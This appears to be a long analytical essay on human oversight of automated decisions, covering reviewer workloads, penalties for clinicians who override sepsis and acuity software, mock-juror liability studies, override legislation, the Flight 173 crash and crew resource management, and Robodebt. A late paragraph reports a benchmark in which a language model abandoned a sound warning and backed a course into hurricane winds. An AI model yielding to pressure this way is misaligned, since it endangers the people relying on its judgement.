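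Extra time seems to help most where the system is unsure. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. People given more time found it easier to move away from a wrong AI answer. When people were given more time on cases where the AI had low confidence, and were told why, they made better decisions in cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong. A job centre could have done something similar by scheduling longer interviews for people whose scores fell close to a cut-off, though this wouldn't have helped someone the formula misjudged by a wide margin.

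None of these experiments followed caseworkers through a full day of interviews. They make it likely that short reviews catch fewer errors, but an employer can't use them to determine how many minutes are enough.

### How many reviewers a caseload requires

Once an employer has settled on a time per case, the number of reviewers follows:

reviewers needed = (cases per day × minutes per case) ÷ (working minutes × share of the day free for review)

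The imaginary bank has 600 red lights a day. An analyst works 480 minutes a day and spends 25% of that on breaks, meetings and other duties, which leaves 360 minutes for review.

| Minutes per case | Total review time per day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 minutes | 3.3, so 4 |
| 10 | 6,000 minutes | 16.7, so 17 |

The bank's four analysts could spend three minutes on each case only because they spent seven and a half hours a day on reviews. With six hours each, they would have 2.4 minutes per case. Both figures hold only if nobody is ill or on holiday and analysts review as well at five o'clock as at nine. The latter is doubtful, given what is known about fatigue among loan officers.

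The bank could also divide the time unevenly. If it can identify the 60 most doubtful cases, it can give them ten minutes each and the other 540 one minute each. This takes 1,140 minutes, slightly less than giving every case two minutes, but an error among the 540 will almost certainly go undetected.

### The extra minutes an override costs

The formula uses an average, but agreeing and disagreeing rarely take the same time. Suppose an analyst needs two minutes to agree with a red light and ten more to override it, because overriding it requires phoning the applicant and writing a justification. Each of the four analysts has a quota of 150 cases a day.

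An analyst who agrees with everything finishes in 300 minutes and has an hour to spare. That hour is enough for six overrides, or 4% of the cases. (The similarity to the Polish figure is a coincidence.) If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, it makes 15 errors, and even an analyst who recognises them all can correct only six within the working day. In the earlier formula for the error rate, the quota therefore limits *d*, the share of errors corrected, to 40%, however competent the analyst is. Correcting all 15 would lengthen the day to 450 minutes, including an hour and a half of overtime.

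A higher quota removes even this margin. At 180 cases a day, agreeing every time takes all 360 minutes, so any override means working late or leaving other cases undone. One override takes as long as six agreements, so an analyst who overrides will look slow to a manager who counts only completed cases. This penalises disagreement even if nobody threatens the analyst.

The overrides themselves add little to the bank's staff costs. If analysts override 10% of cases, the average time per case rises from two minutes to three, and the bank needs five analysts instead of four. This assumes that analysts can notice an error in two minutes. If they need ten, the bank again needs at least 17 analysts.

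Without hiring more staff, the bank could count an override as six cases towards the quota. It could also shorten the paperwork. If an override took three extra minutes instead of ten, the spare hour would cover 20 overrides, more than the 15 errors in the pile. The written reason could be a single line, as in the log Pesapane suggests for radiologists. The bank could ask for the same line on a random sample of agreements, so that staff could no longer be sure of avoiding an explanation by accepting the computer's answer.

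## Penalties for nurses and doctors who override

Software at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento flagged one of oncology nurse Melissa Beebe's patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm wasn't taking the patient's leukaemia into account. Hospital rules still required nurses to follow a protocol once the software flagged a patient for sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023. Beebe could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong.

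National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed about 2,300 members in early 2024. About half said their employers used algorithms to determine patients' acuity, meaning how ill they are and how much nursing they need. Of that half, 69%, or roughly 800 nurses, said the computed scores differed from their own assessments (Advisory Board, 2024). The scores depend on nurses entering data in real time, so they may be out of date when a nurse is too busy to do so. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports that 29% said they could not override the software when they disagreed with it.

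These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The respondents were union members, they amount to about 1% of the union's current membership, and nurses with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. The union also used the results to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care. A nurse who disagreed with only one score all year could give the same answer as one who disagreed on every shift, and the survey couldn't establish whether the nurse or the score was right. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that Beebe's hospital was the only one with such a rule.

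Hospitals reply that clinicians already make the decisions. In California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans told state senators that health care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". When Kaiser Permanente's nurses picketed its hospitals over AI in September 2026, a Kaiser spokesperson similarly said that the tools support clinicians, who decide, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. But "clinician" covers both doctors and nurses. At UC Davis the clinician with the final say was the doctor, so the hospitals' statement and Beebe's account can both be true.

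### Approval, records and discipline

A rule like the one at UC Davis makes the software's output the default. A nurse who agrees with an alert starts the protocol, but one who disagrees has to reach a doctor, explain why the alert is wrong and get permission, all while caring for other patients. Requiring a doctor's approval can be worth the delay if it stops bad overrides more often than good ones. The threat of discipline can also keep a nurse from asking at all.

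Electronic records make it easy to find out who overrode the software. The *Right to Override Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, defines "override data" as any data on whether people adhere to or deviate from a system's outputs, including data about a particular professional. A manager with such data could see that one nurse follows 98% of alerts and another 90%. The second nurse would have more decisions to explain, although, as with the police officers who used VioGén, the percentages don't show which nurse has better judgement.

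Discipline can be much milder than dismissal and still discourage people from overriding. The penalties the bill would forbid include suspension and demotion, but also a worse work schedule, a poor performance review, a missed promotion, a retaliatory investigation, and the loss of a doctor's permission to admit patients to the hospital. The bill's list is not evidence of how often hospitals impose these penalties. Fear can keep people from overriding even where penalties are rare, as it probably did among the Polish job centre staff who worried about their supervisors.

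### Who gets the blame

Take an alert that calls for treatment. There are four possible outcomes for the clinician:

| | The alert was right | The alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | The patient gets the right care, and nobody asks questions | The patient gets needless care, but the clinician can point to the protocol, the software and colleagues who would have done the same |
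| Clinician overrides it | The patient goes untreated, and the record shows that one person ignored a correct warning | The patient avoids needless care, and probably nobody notices |

Clinicians who wrongly override an automated recommendation take the blame alone, but they share it with others if they follow a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. They also get little credit for a correct override, because the harm it prevented never happened.

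A little arithmetic shows how this could change decisions. Let *p* be the probability, in the clinician's own judgement, that the output is wrong. Let *B*ₒ be the blame for a wrong override and *B*𝒻 the blame for wrongly following. Someone who cared only about avoiding blame would override when

p·B𝒻 > (1 − p)·Bₒ, or p > Bₒ ÷ (Bₒ + B𝒻).

If wrongly overriding the software and wrongly following it attract equal blame, a nurse trying to minimize blame will override it only when more than 50% sure that it is wrong. If a wrong override attracts nine times as much blame, the threshold rises to 90%, and a nurse who is 70% sure that the software is wrong will still follow it.

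Whether this is bad for patients depends on how much harm each mistake does, and harm can replace blame in the same formula. If leaving real sepsis untreated does 19 times as much harm as treating a patient who doesn't have it, a nurse should override a sepsis alert only when more than 95% sure that it is wrong. The blame-driven threshold of 90% would then be slightly too low. Some reluctance to override a sepsis alert is therefore sensible, and Beebe's story alone isn't enough to conclude that her hospital's rule was a mistake.

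Fear of a penalty does far more damage when the software gives the all-clear. If a score rates a patient as stable and the nurse wants to check on him every hour, a needless check takes a few minutes, while a missed decline can kill him. With the same ratio of harms, the nurse should override whenever the chance that the score is wrong exceeds 5%. A nurse who fears a penalty and waits until that chance is near 50% will let many dangerous all-clears stand. Nurses are probably blamed less for excessive caution, although one whose overrides keep requiring extra staff may still be criticized.

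Following the software can also expose a clinician to blame, so it isn't always the safe choice that the table suggests. When a patient sues over a faulty recommendation, the hospital or the vendor may argue that the clinician should have overridden it, and that the failure to do so was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, a California bill on overrides, said that health care workers risk professional and legal blame when they follow algorithmic recommendations that fail (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026)).

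### How mock jurors judge the same choice

For doctors, much of the fear is about malpractice suits. These usually depend on whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. The legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* conclude that the law makes it safest to use AI to confirm a decision the doctor would have made anyway. On that view, a doctor who rejects unusual advice from an AI and gives standard care has little to fear, while a doctor who follows the advice would be blamed.

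Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability*, tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. In a nationally representative sample, 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended a drug dosage to a doctor. The recommendation was either standard or nonstandard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was always harmed. Participants then assessed the doctor's decision against what most doctors, and a reasonable doctor, would do in similar circumstances.

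When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice had a lower risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. This difference is only partly a penalty for overriding, because the doctors who rejected the advice also gave nonstandard care. The scenarios in which the AI recommended nonstandard care better separate the effect of overriding from the effect of giving nonstandard care. In those scenarios, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not shield the doctor from liability, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Participants apparently gave some weight to whether the AI's advice matched the doctor's decision, which supports the asymmetry in the table and goes against the scholars' expectation.

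Radiology gives a more direct test, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI finding has made the kind of wrong override that clinicians fear. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, mock jurors were more inclined to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. A later study in *Nature Health* gave mock jurors a malpractice case in which a patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that the jurors' view of the doctor's liability depended on how the AI fitted into the clinician's workflow. A hospital that designs the workflow therefore has some influence over its radiologists' risk of being held liable.

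Mock jurors are only a rough guide to courts because they read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with each other. Tobia said, in a statement quoted by DOTmed, that many such cases would never reach a jury, and that the outcome of one that did would depend partly on medical experts. Jurors' attitudes may still affect settlements, since lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind.

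The experiments are even further from Beebe's situation, because they concern doctors and she feared discipline, which is mainly up to her employer. Managers see how a nurse behaves over months and have a protocol to enforce, so they may well be harsher than jurors about an override that did no harm, or more forgiving about one that did.

### Bills and laws in 2025 and 2026

The *Right to Override Act* would protect overrides more directly than any other measure here. Employers would have to let health care professionals promptly override an automated output when, in their professional judgement, this is appropriate for the patient, and could not penalise them for doing so. The bill would apply to doctors, nurses, home health aides, and people who make coverage decisions for health insurers.

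Under the bill, the Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and up to ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each unlawful penalty on top of lost pay. For complaints to the department, the bill uses the burden of proof from the US law on airline whistleblowers. An employee need only show that the protected act contributed to the penalty, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the penalty anyway.

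None of this is law. LegiScan's page for the *Right to Override Act* (2025), last copied at the end of August 2026, listed no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee in October 2025.

The original version of California's AB 2575 would have banned retaliation against workers who provide patient care, whether they overrode the technology or complied with it. Protecting both choices makes sense because it stops employers from making either one riskier for the worker. The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from using the superseding-cause defence, so they could not have escaped liability by blaming the nurse who failed to object.

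In April 2026 the bill's author agreed to narrow it to ban only retaliation "based solely on" the override or the reliance. The word "solely" would have made the protection much weaker. If a hospital suspended a nurse who had overridden an alert and had also been late twice that month, it could cite the lateness as a defense. Under the federal bill, the hospital would have to prove that it would have suspended her for the lateness alone.

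The legislature passed AB 2575, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he found the "solely" standard, which had been added to meet opponents' concerns, impractical. He also said that the state's labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care.

Newsom signed two other bills on the same day that help in part:

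- AB 1979, in force from 1 January 2027, obliges health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to exercise independent judgement when software informs care. Facilities also may not let AI perform clinical functions on its own that legally require a licence.
- SB 947, in force from 1 July 2027, covers employers in general. A company may not discipline or dismiss someone on the basis of software output alone, and a person has to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review.

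A nurse could argue that a rule requiring a doctor's approval for every override violates AB 1979. The hospital would answer that the law protects judgement only within a nurse's *scope of practice*, the tasks that the licence allows, and that withholding a sepsis protocol falls outside it. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) describes enforcement through the professional licensing boards, which would do little to help a nurse recover lost shifts. SB 947 would help if a hospital disciplined her because a program gave her a low adherence score, but it wouldn't help much if her manager had read the chart and disagreed with her.

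The hospital association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, ended up neutral on AB 1979 but opposed AB 2575. They could accept a general duty to respect clinical judgement more easily than a worker's right to file a complaint about a penalty. Besides the retaliation ban, they objected to AB 2575's disclosure rules and scope.

*Can AI Replace Doctors* (2026) describes another approach, Arizona's H.B. 2175 of May 2025, which requires human clinicians to review denials of insurance claims and prior authorisations. Requiring a person to review denials does not by itself protect a reviewer who approves more claims than the insurer would like. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, combines a staffing duty with protection from dismissal.

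Union contracts could fill some of the gap, and the federal bill expressly leaves them intact. National Nurses United demands a right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge" when clinically appropriate. The demand doesn't bind a hospital unless the union gets it into a contract. A nurse could then usually dispute a penalty through the contract's grievance procedure.

### When the override is the mistake

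Hospitals reasonably object that a ban on penalties for overriding could also protect a nurse who ignores a correct sepsis alert because she is tired, careless or overconfident. In its letter to the senators, the coalition claimed that AB 2575 would expose a hospital to liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline, leaving it no way to deal with harmful overrides.

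The coalition's claim seems too strong for the version the committee proposed in April, which kept every worker's duty to meet the applicable standard of care. The federal bill likewise does not protect anyone from a malpractice or negligence claim. But the coalition has a point about how disputes would go. The hospital says it punished a nurse for poor care, and she says it punished her for overriding the software. Often both are describing the same act, so someone has to judge whether the override was reasonable, which Newsom thought a labor commissioner couldn't do.

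One answer is to protect nurses and doctors who record a sound reason for an override. Beebe might have written, "Has leukaemia, alert doesn't account for it, no other signs of infection, will recheck in 30 minutes." (The last two details are invented.) Other nurses and doctors could judge whether the reason was sound given what she knew, whatever happened to the patient. If it was, the hospital could not penalise her. If she gave no reason, or one that no competent nurse would accept, the usual rules on discipline would apply. Peer reviewers would have the expertise that the labor commissioner lacks, though they should not include the manager who imposed the penalty.

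Requiring a written reason puts a burden on staff who override, as in the Polish job centres, where only staff who changed a profile had to justify their decision. One line is probably enough, and in an emergency a nurse should be able to write it afterwards. The record also creates a legal risk, since a patient's lawyer may read it. The federal bill would generally forbid employers to share override data on identifiable professionals, but it makes an exception for malpractice and negligence cases. A clinician with a good reason will usually be better off having written it down, but one with only a vague hunch may follow the software instead.

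That would lose some good overrides, because experienced nurses sometimes notice that a patient is getting worse before they can say why. The rule could therefore require less justification when an override adds care. "Looks worse than an hour ago" should be enough to protect a nurse who watches a patient more closely than the score indicates, but it would be a poor reason to withhold treatment for sepsis.

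## Speaking up in airline cockpits and to algorithms

Junior hospital staff may keep their doubts to themselves even when the hospital promises never to punish an override. Airlines have worked on this problem for decades. Fear of discipline should matter less in a cockpit than on a ward, because a first officer who doesn't challenge the captain's mistake may die in the crash.

### An hour of fuel over Portland

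On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was descending towards Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump. Only the light for the nose gear came on. The captain circled near the airport while he checked the gear and the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon, December 28, 1978* (1979), the plane began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, which gave it about an hour of flying time.

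By about 17:49 the plane had 5,000 pounds of fuel left. The captain asked the flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew, to work out the landing weight after another 15 minutes, assuming three or four thousand pounds of fuel would remain. In fact, 15 minutes would use about 3,300 pounds and leave 1,700. The flight engineer objected, but then gave 3,000 pounds for the landing calculation.

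| Fuel left | What the junior crew said | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pounds | Flight engineer: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here" | Had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds |
| 4,000 pounds | The first officer asked how much fuel they had, and the flight engineer told him | Sent the flight engineer to see how the cabin was getting on |
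| 3,000 pounds | Flight engineer: about three thousand left, "and that's it" | Said "Okay" and discussed what to do if the gear collapsed on landing |
| One engine failing | First officer: they were going to lose an engine | Asked why |

When the flight engineer reported 3,000 pounds of fuel, the plane was about five nautical miles from the airport and flying away from it, with less than 14 minutes of fuel left. The NTSB found that the first officer did not directly say they should get the plane on the ground until an engine had stopped. The other three engines then also ran out of fuel. The plane crashed into a suburb six nautical miles from the airport, killing eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer.

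The NTSB held the captain mainly responsible. It also found that the other two flight crew members had contributed by failing either to fully grasp how critical the fuel was or to get their concern across to him. The flight engineer's objection suggests he understood at least part of the problem. But he never told the captain how many minutes of fuel they had left, even though the captain was planning the landing in minutes.

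United's operations manual required crew members to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but the NTSB thought a captain's stature and management style could still subtly pressure a crew to go along with him. This pressure is called an authority gradient. The NTSB also warned that a captain may take a first officer's silence as confirmation that he is right. A bank may similarly misread its analysts' agreement with a credit model as confirmation that the model is right.

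### Which errors went unchallenged

Flight 173 is one of 37 cases in the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), which covers major investigations from 1978 to 1990 in which the board had cited the crew's actions. The reviewers identified 302 errors. In 70 of these, one crew member failed to monitor or challenge another's error. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 cases, and first officers accounted for 54 of the 70.

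Most of the unchallenged errors mattered a great deal. NTSB had already cited 53 of the 70 as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing to it. Crews also let some kinds of error pass much more often than others:

| Type of error | Errors found | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation, such as setting no time limit for starting the approach | 19 | 13 | 68% |
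| Tactical decisions, such as continuing to circle | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

A first officer can point out a skipped checklist without implying much about the captain. Telling the captain to abandon a landing questions his judgement, and the NTSB suggests that a first officer may worry about seeming to challenge his authority. Timing also makes it harder to object. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged tactical errors, the captain had failed to do something, so there was often no particular moment to speak up. Over Portland, each minute of circling looked much like the one before. A radiologist faces a similar problem when software fails to flag a cancer.

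The study is weaker evidence that crew members kept quiet than it looks from the numbers. The reviewers could not tell whether a crew member had missed an error or had seen it and said nothing. They also looked only at accidents, so they could not count the flights on which a first officer's challenge prevented one. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job, and some may not have known enough to recognise the error.

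### From crew resource management to the two-challenge rule

After the Portland crash, the NTSB recommended teaching captains the merits of participative management and teaching the rest of the cockpit crew to be assertive. United launched the industry's first programme of *crew resource management* (CRM) in 1980, according to Eddie, a pilot who analyses accidents on the website Code 7700. CRM teaches a crew to draw on everyone with relevant information, including flight attendants and dispatchers on the ground.

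Guidance that the US aviation regulator issued in 1993 divides CRM training into three stages:

1. Crews learn the ideas in a classroom, through lectures, videos and group exercises.
2. They regularly practise as a full crew in a simulator, then watch recordings of themselves and get feedback.
3. Instructors, check pilots and managers reinforce the same behaviour in everyday flying.

*Graded assertion* gives a junior crew member a sequence of increasingly direct things to say. On Flight 173, the flight engineer might have gone through these steps (the wording is invented):

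1. Ask a question: "How much fuel do you want to land with?"
2. State the problem: "Another fifteen minutes leaves us with 1,700 pounds."
3. Propose an action: "We need to start the approach now."
4. Demand it: "Captain, we're about to run out of fuel. Turn towards the runway."

The real crew mostly stayed at the first step, and the flight engineer got about halfway through the second. Learning the sequence in advance helps because otherwise a person who has just made one polite remark and heard "Okay" has to decide alone whether to be rude.

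Under the *two-challenge rule*, a crew member who has raised a safety concern twice without an adequate response takes action, for example by taking over the controls. In an operating theatre, the equivalent is usually to call in another senior doctor. The rule therefore gives the junior person authority to act without the senior one's consent. *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up* cites evidence that the rule can help trainee anaesthetists become more assertive, as can *advocacy-inquiry*, in which a person describes what worries them and then asks how the other person sees it.

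A captain can also reduce the authority gradient by telling the crew before take-off that he wants to hear their objections. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), a randomised trial, tested this idea in a simulated operation. After 55 medical students had learned to burn tissue before cutting it, a senior surgeon told each one either that their opinion was important or that they should do as he said and save their questions for next time. He later told them to cut without burning. Of the students he had encouraged, 82% questioned the instruction and didn't cut, compared with 30% of those he had discouraged.

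That is a very large effect for a few sentences. But every surgeon in the trial gave either encouragement or discouragement, so either could account for most of the difference. The students had also just learned the correct order, which made the mistake unusually easy to recognise.

### Attitudes, behaviour and accidents

CRM training improves what crews say about teamwork. But the US regulator warns in its guidance that research found these attitudes drifted back to their former level when airlines didn't repeat the training.

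There is less evidence that training changes what people do. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a literature review, found two studies in which interns and residents spoke up more after training. Three others found that more participants *felt able* to speak up, which is easier to achieve. *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015), a randomised simulation study, found that a workshop did not produce the hoped-for improvement.

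After decades of crew resource management (CRM), aircrew still reported that they often kept quiet. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew members, who said they had stayed silent in half of the situations when they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers (the leaders of the cabin crew) were silent most often. People mainly feared damaging relationships or being punished, and some cited operational pressure. These are recollections, and people may remember the times they regret keeping quiet better than the times they said something routine.

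Hospital staff report more silence but also some progress. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), from the US nursing association AACN, reports a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators. Nearly a third said they speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful, up from 10% in a 2005 survey. Both surveys relied on self-reports rather than observation. The co-sponsor, Crucial Learning, sells communication training.

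Cockpit recordings do not rely on people's memories. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 14,128 turns of conversation from 172 accidents. Crew members had voiced a safety concern in all but two of those accidents, so the crashes cannot be explained simply by crews not daring to speak. On Flight 173, too, the junior crew raised the subject of fuel several times.

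The sample can't show how often speaking up works, because it excludes flights on which a first officer's warning led the captain to turn back and no accident followed. Counting hints and firm demands alike as speaking up also hides the distinction that graded assertion is meant to teach. The recordings do show that a captain can hear a concern without changing his plan. Noort and colleagues therefore put more weight on how senior people respond. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, analysed 45 flight-deck transcripts and concluded that engaging with a concern helps a crew reach a shared and accurate picture of the danger. Over Portland, the captain acknowledged the fuel figure with "Okay" but did not engage with it.

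It is harder to establish whether CRM has prevented accidents. Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening had changed over the decades, but only in settings with low *power distance*, where people are less ready to accept inequality as legitimate. They treat this as a sign that CRM has partly worked. Aircraft, crew selection and wider workplace culture also changed over this period, so the trend isn't enough to measure the effect of the training.

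Accident counts have the same weakness. Passenger deaths per million boardings in the United States fell from 0.42 in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures the NTSB cited, but CRM was still voluntary then. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed 169 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995. It judged that pilots' performance had helped cause about 30% of them, and that in at least a third of those the pilots had not used CRM principles correctly. Better training might solve that problem, but the review doesn't show how many accidents the existing training had prevented.

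### Deferring to the software or to the people who bought it

An override log doesn't record why a nurse let a wrong AI recommendation stand. She may have trusted the software more than her own judgment, or she may have been sure it was wrong but left the recommendation alone because the head of department had championed the purchase.

Experiments on automation bias mostly measure deference to the advice itself. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, for instance, often followed a sham AI even though no employer had bought it. The physicians in *Do as AI say* also deferred to human colleagues, so such deference doesn't show that people treat software as a superior.

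Clinicians don't sound especially deferential to AI when researchers ask them, either. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, only 47% of respondents agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights, and interviewees insisted on being able to override them. But people can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular output at the end of a long shift.

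The way software presents its advice may give it some of the status that rank gives a captain. *Power Distance and Psychological Safety in LLM Counseling* compared written scenarios in which a language model gave advice in different styles. When the model took the position of an authority, readers felt less able to manage the matter themselves, even if the advice was also warm and accepting. A less authoritative style had the opposite effect. The experiment measured how confident readers felt, but not how willing they were to reject a bad recommendation. Still, a designer could easily replace "Reject" on a loan officer's screen with "The model suggests refusing, mainly because no income is recorded."

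Most of the evidence on deference to the institution is about what people say or expect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied AI support for trauma teams, who treat severely injured patients within minutes. It argues that if an organisation makes it risky for clinicians to disagree with the AI, for instance by storing recommendations that a lawyer could later use in a malpractice suit, the clinician loses some authority to the AI but keeps all the responsibility. Melissa Beebe's case fits this description because her hospital's rule, not faith in the sepsis algorithm, held her back.

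Researchers now usually study speaking up through *psychological safety*, the shared belief that people in a team can take interpersonal risks such as admitting doubt. *Algorithmic inclusion?* makes a theoretical argument that software's apparent objectivity can discourage teams from questioning it, and that leaders can counteract this by openly asking for other views. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, from 2026, adapts the idea to AI that helps decide which patients to treat first. It defines psychological safety as nurses feeling able to question, override or report a recommendation without blame. That definition is useful to anyone who employs reviewers, but the study relates it to nurses' intention to *use* the system, which does not show whether they catch errors.

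Bienefeld's own research moved from aircrew to AI. In *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023), 180 intensive care doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated cases. In higher-performing teams, consulting the AI was associated with more speaking up and more new hypotheses. Consulting human colleagues was associated with less of both, regardless of the team's performance. Perhaps people don't lose face by asking a machine, and a junior nurse can cite its answer when speaking up. Because the study was observational, it is equally possible that confident teams do more of everything. Speaking up to a colleague is also different from overruling the AI.

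An experiment could separate deference to the software from deference to the institution by giving reviewers the same wrong outputs and changing only who sees their overrides. If overrides become more common when no manager can see them, reviewers were deferring to the institution. If overrides remain rare, the reviewers more likely trusted the software or failed to notice the error. Practice with known errors may help reviewers who trust the software too much, but it does little for those who are afraid of their manager.

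### Which remedies carry over

The flight engineer had to persuade the captain because the captain decided where the plane went. A loan adviser with real authority to override the software doesn't have to persuade anyone, which makes disagreeing easier but also removes a safeguard. A captain with a good reason for his plan can explain it, and the first officer can then withdraw a mistaken objection. The adviser can't have that exchange with a credit score, so a mistaken override goes through unless a colleague questions it.

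A language model can respond when a person challenges it, but that may not help. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) places language models in crews under pressure, including as the flight engineer in a scenario based on Flight 173. Claude Fable 5.1 passed that scenario. In another, set on a ship, Qwen 3.7 Max first gave reasons for calling the captain. It then changed its position, dismissed a third mate's rough plot as unverified, and favoured holding a course that would take the ship into hurricane-force winds. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model's change of position is poor evidence that the person arguing with it was right.

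A captain may also hesitate or sound unsure, which gives a first officer an opening to speak up. Most software presents a guess in the same format as a near-certainty, unless its designers add a display of uncertainty. The most common fear in Bienefeld and Grote's survey was damaging a relationship. A reviewer who questions a credit model has no relationship with it to damage and no reason to fear retaliation from it, but can reasonably worry about relationships with the manager who chose the model or with colleagues who have accepted its outputs all year.

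Graded assertion can therefore work only on the people responsible for a score, not on the score itself. An analyst who suspects that the model misjudges early retirees could start by asking the head of credit whether anyone has checked, then show her five cases, then propose a change to the model. The two-challenge rule needs more adaptation. In a single case, a reviewer with the authority to override the score should do so without having to object twice. For a recurring fault, the bank could let an analyst take the problem to someone above the manager after two reports without a proper answer. The staff warnings about Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme, suggest why such a route matters.

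The explicit invitation to disagree can be applied to algorithms with the least change, as long as it comes from someone with power over the reviewer. A head of radiology could tell new staff, "The software misses cancers, and I expect you to overrule it." Nobody in the studies above tested that sentence with AI, so the only grounds for expecting it to work are the surgical trial and common sense. Staff would soon stop believing it if the head complained about every override that slowed the queue.

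Practice with deliberate errors may work better with software than in cockpits. The NTSB suggested in 1994 that the pilot flying a simulator should sometimes make a mistake on purpose, so that the other pilot would have something to challenge. It acknowledged that pilots might carry bad habits into real flights. Practice on old mammograms with wrong AI outputs avoids this risk, because radiologists don't have to make mistakes on purpose.

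The NTSB also wanted captains to practise *receiving* challenges, in training and in annual checks. The managers of people who review automated decisions need the same practice. When the analyst reports the early retirees, the head of credit could reply within a week, say which cases she looked at, and explain what she will change or why she thinks the model is right. If she only says "Okay", the analyst, like the flight engineer, will learn little from the reply.

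## Who can suspend a system, in Robodebt and in a hospital sepsis alert

Even if the head of credit agrees that the model misjudges people who retire early, she may have no power to change or stop it. Her analysts can then only keep overriding refusals one at a time, and the errors they miss accumulate.

If a fault causes 20 errors in a lender's 1,000 automated decisions each week, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors, eight people a week still receive a wrong decision, or 416 over a year. Suspending the model after four weeks would limit the total to 32.

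Individual reviewers may not realise the system has a fault. If 20 reviewers share the 1,000 decisions, each reviews 50 a week and sees about one of these errors, which looks like an unusual applicant. Only someone who adds up the overrides can see that a dozen a week have the same cause. Overrides also cannot correct cases that no reviewer sees, and Robodebt produced a great many of those.

### How averaging created debts

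Robodebt is the common name for a programme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, designed and operated it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the programme in July 2023. The commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the debts arose.

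By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole financial year. Software compared these totals with what people had declared to Centrelink and prompted them to explain any discrepancy online. If someone didn't reply, or their details didn't explain the discrepancy, the software used a method called income averaging, which spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

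Take a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights and assumes that she earned A$500 in each, including those in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have received A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. With the programme's 10% penalty, she gets a bill for A$2,860 and owes nothing. (The student and the benefit rule are invented.)

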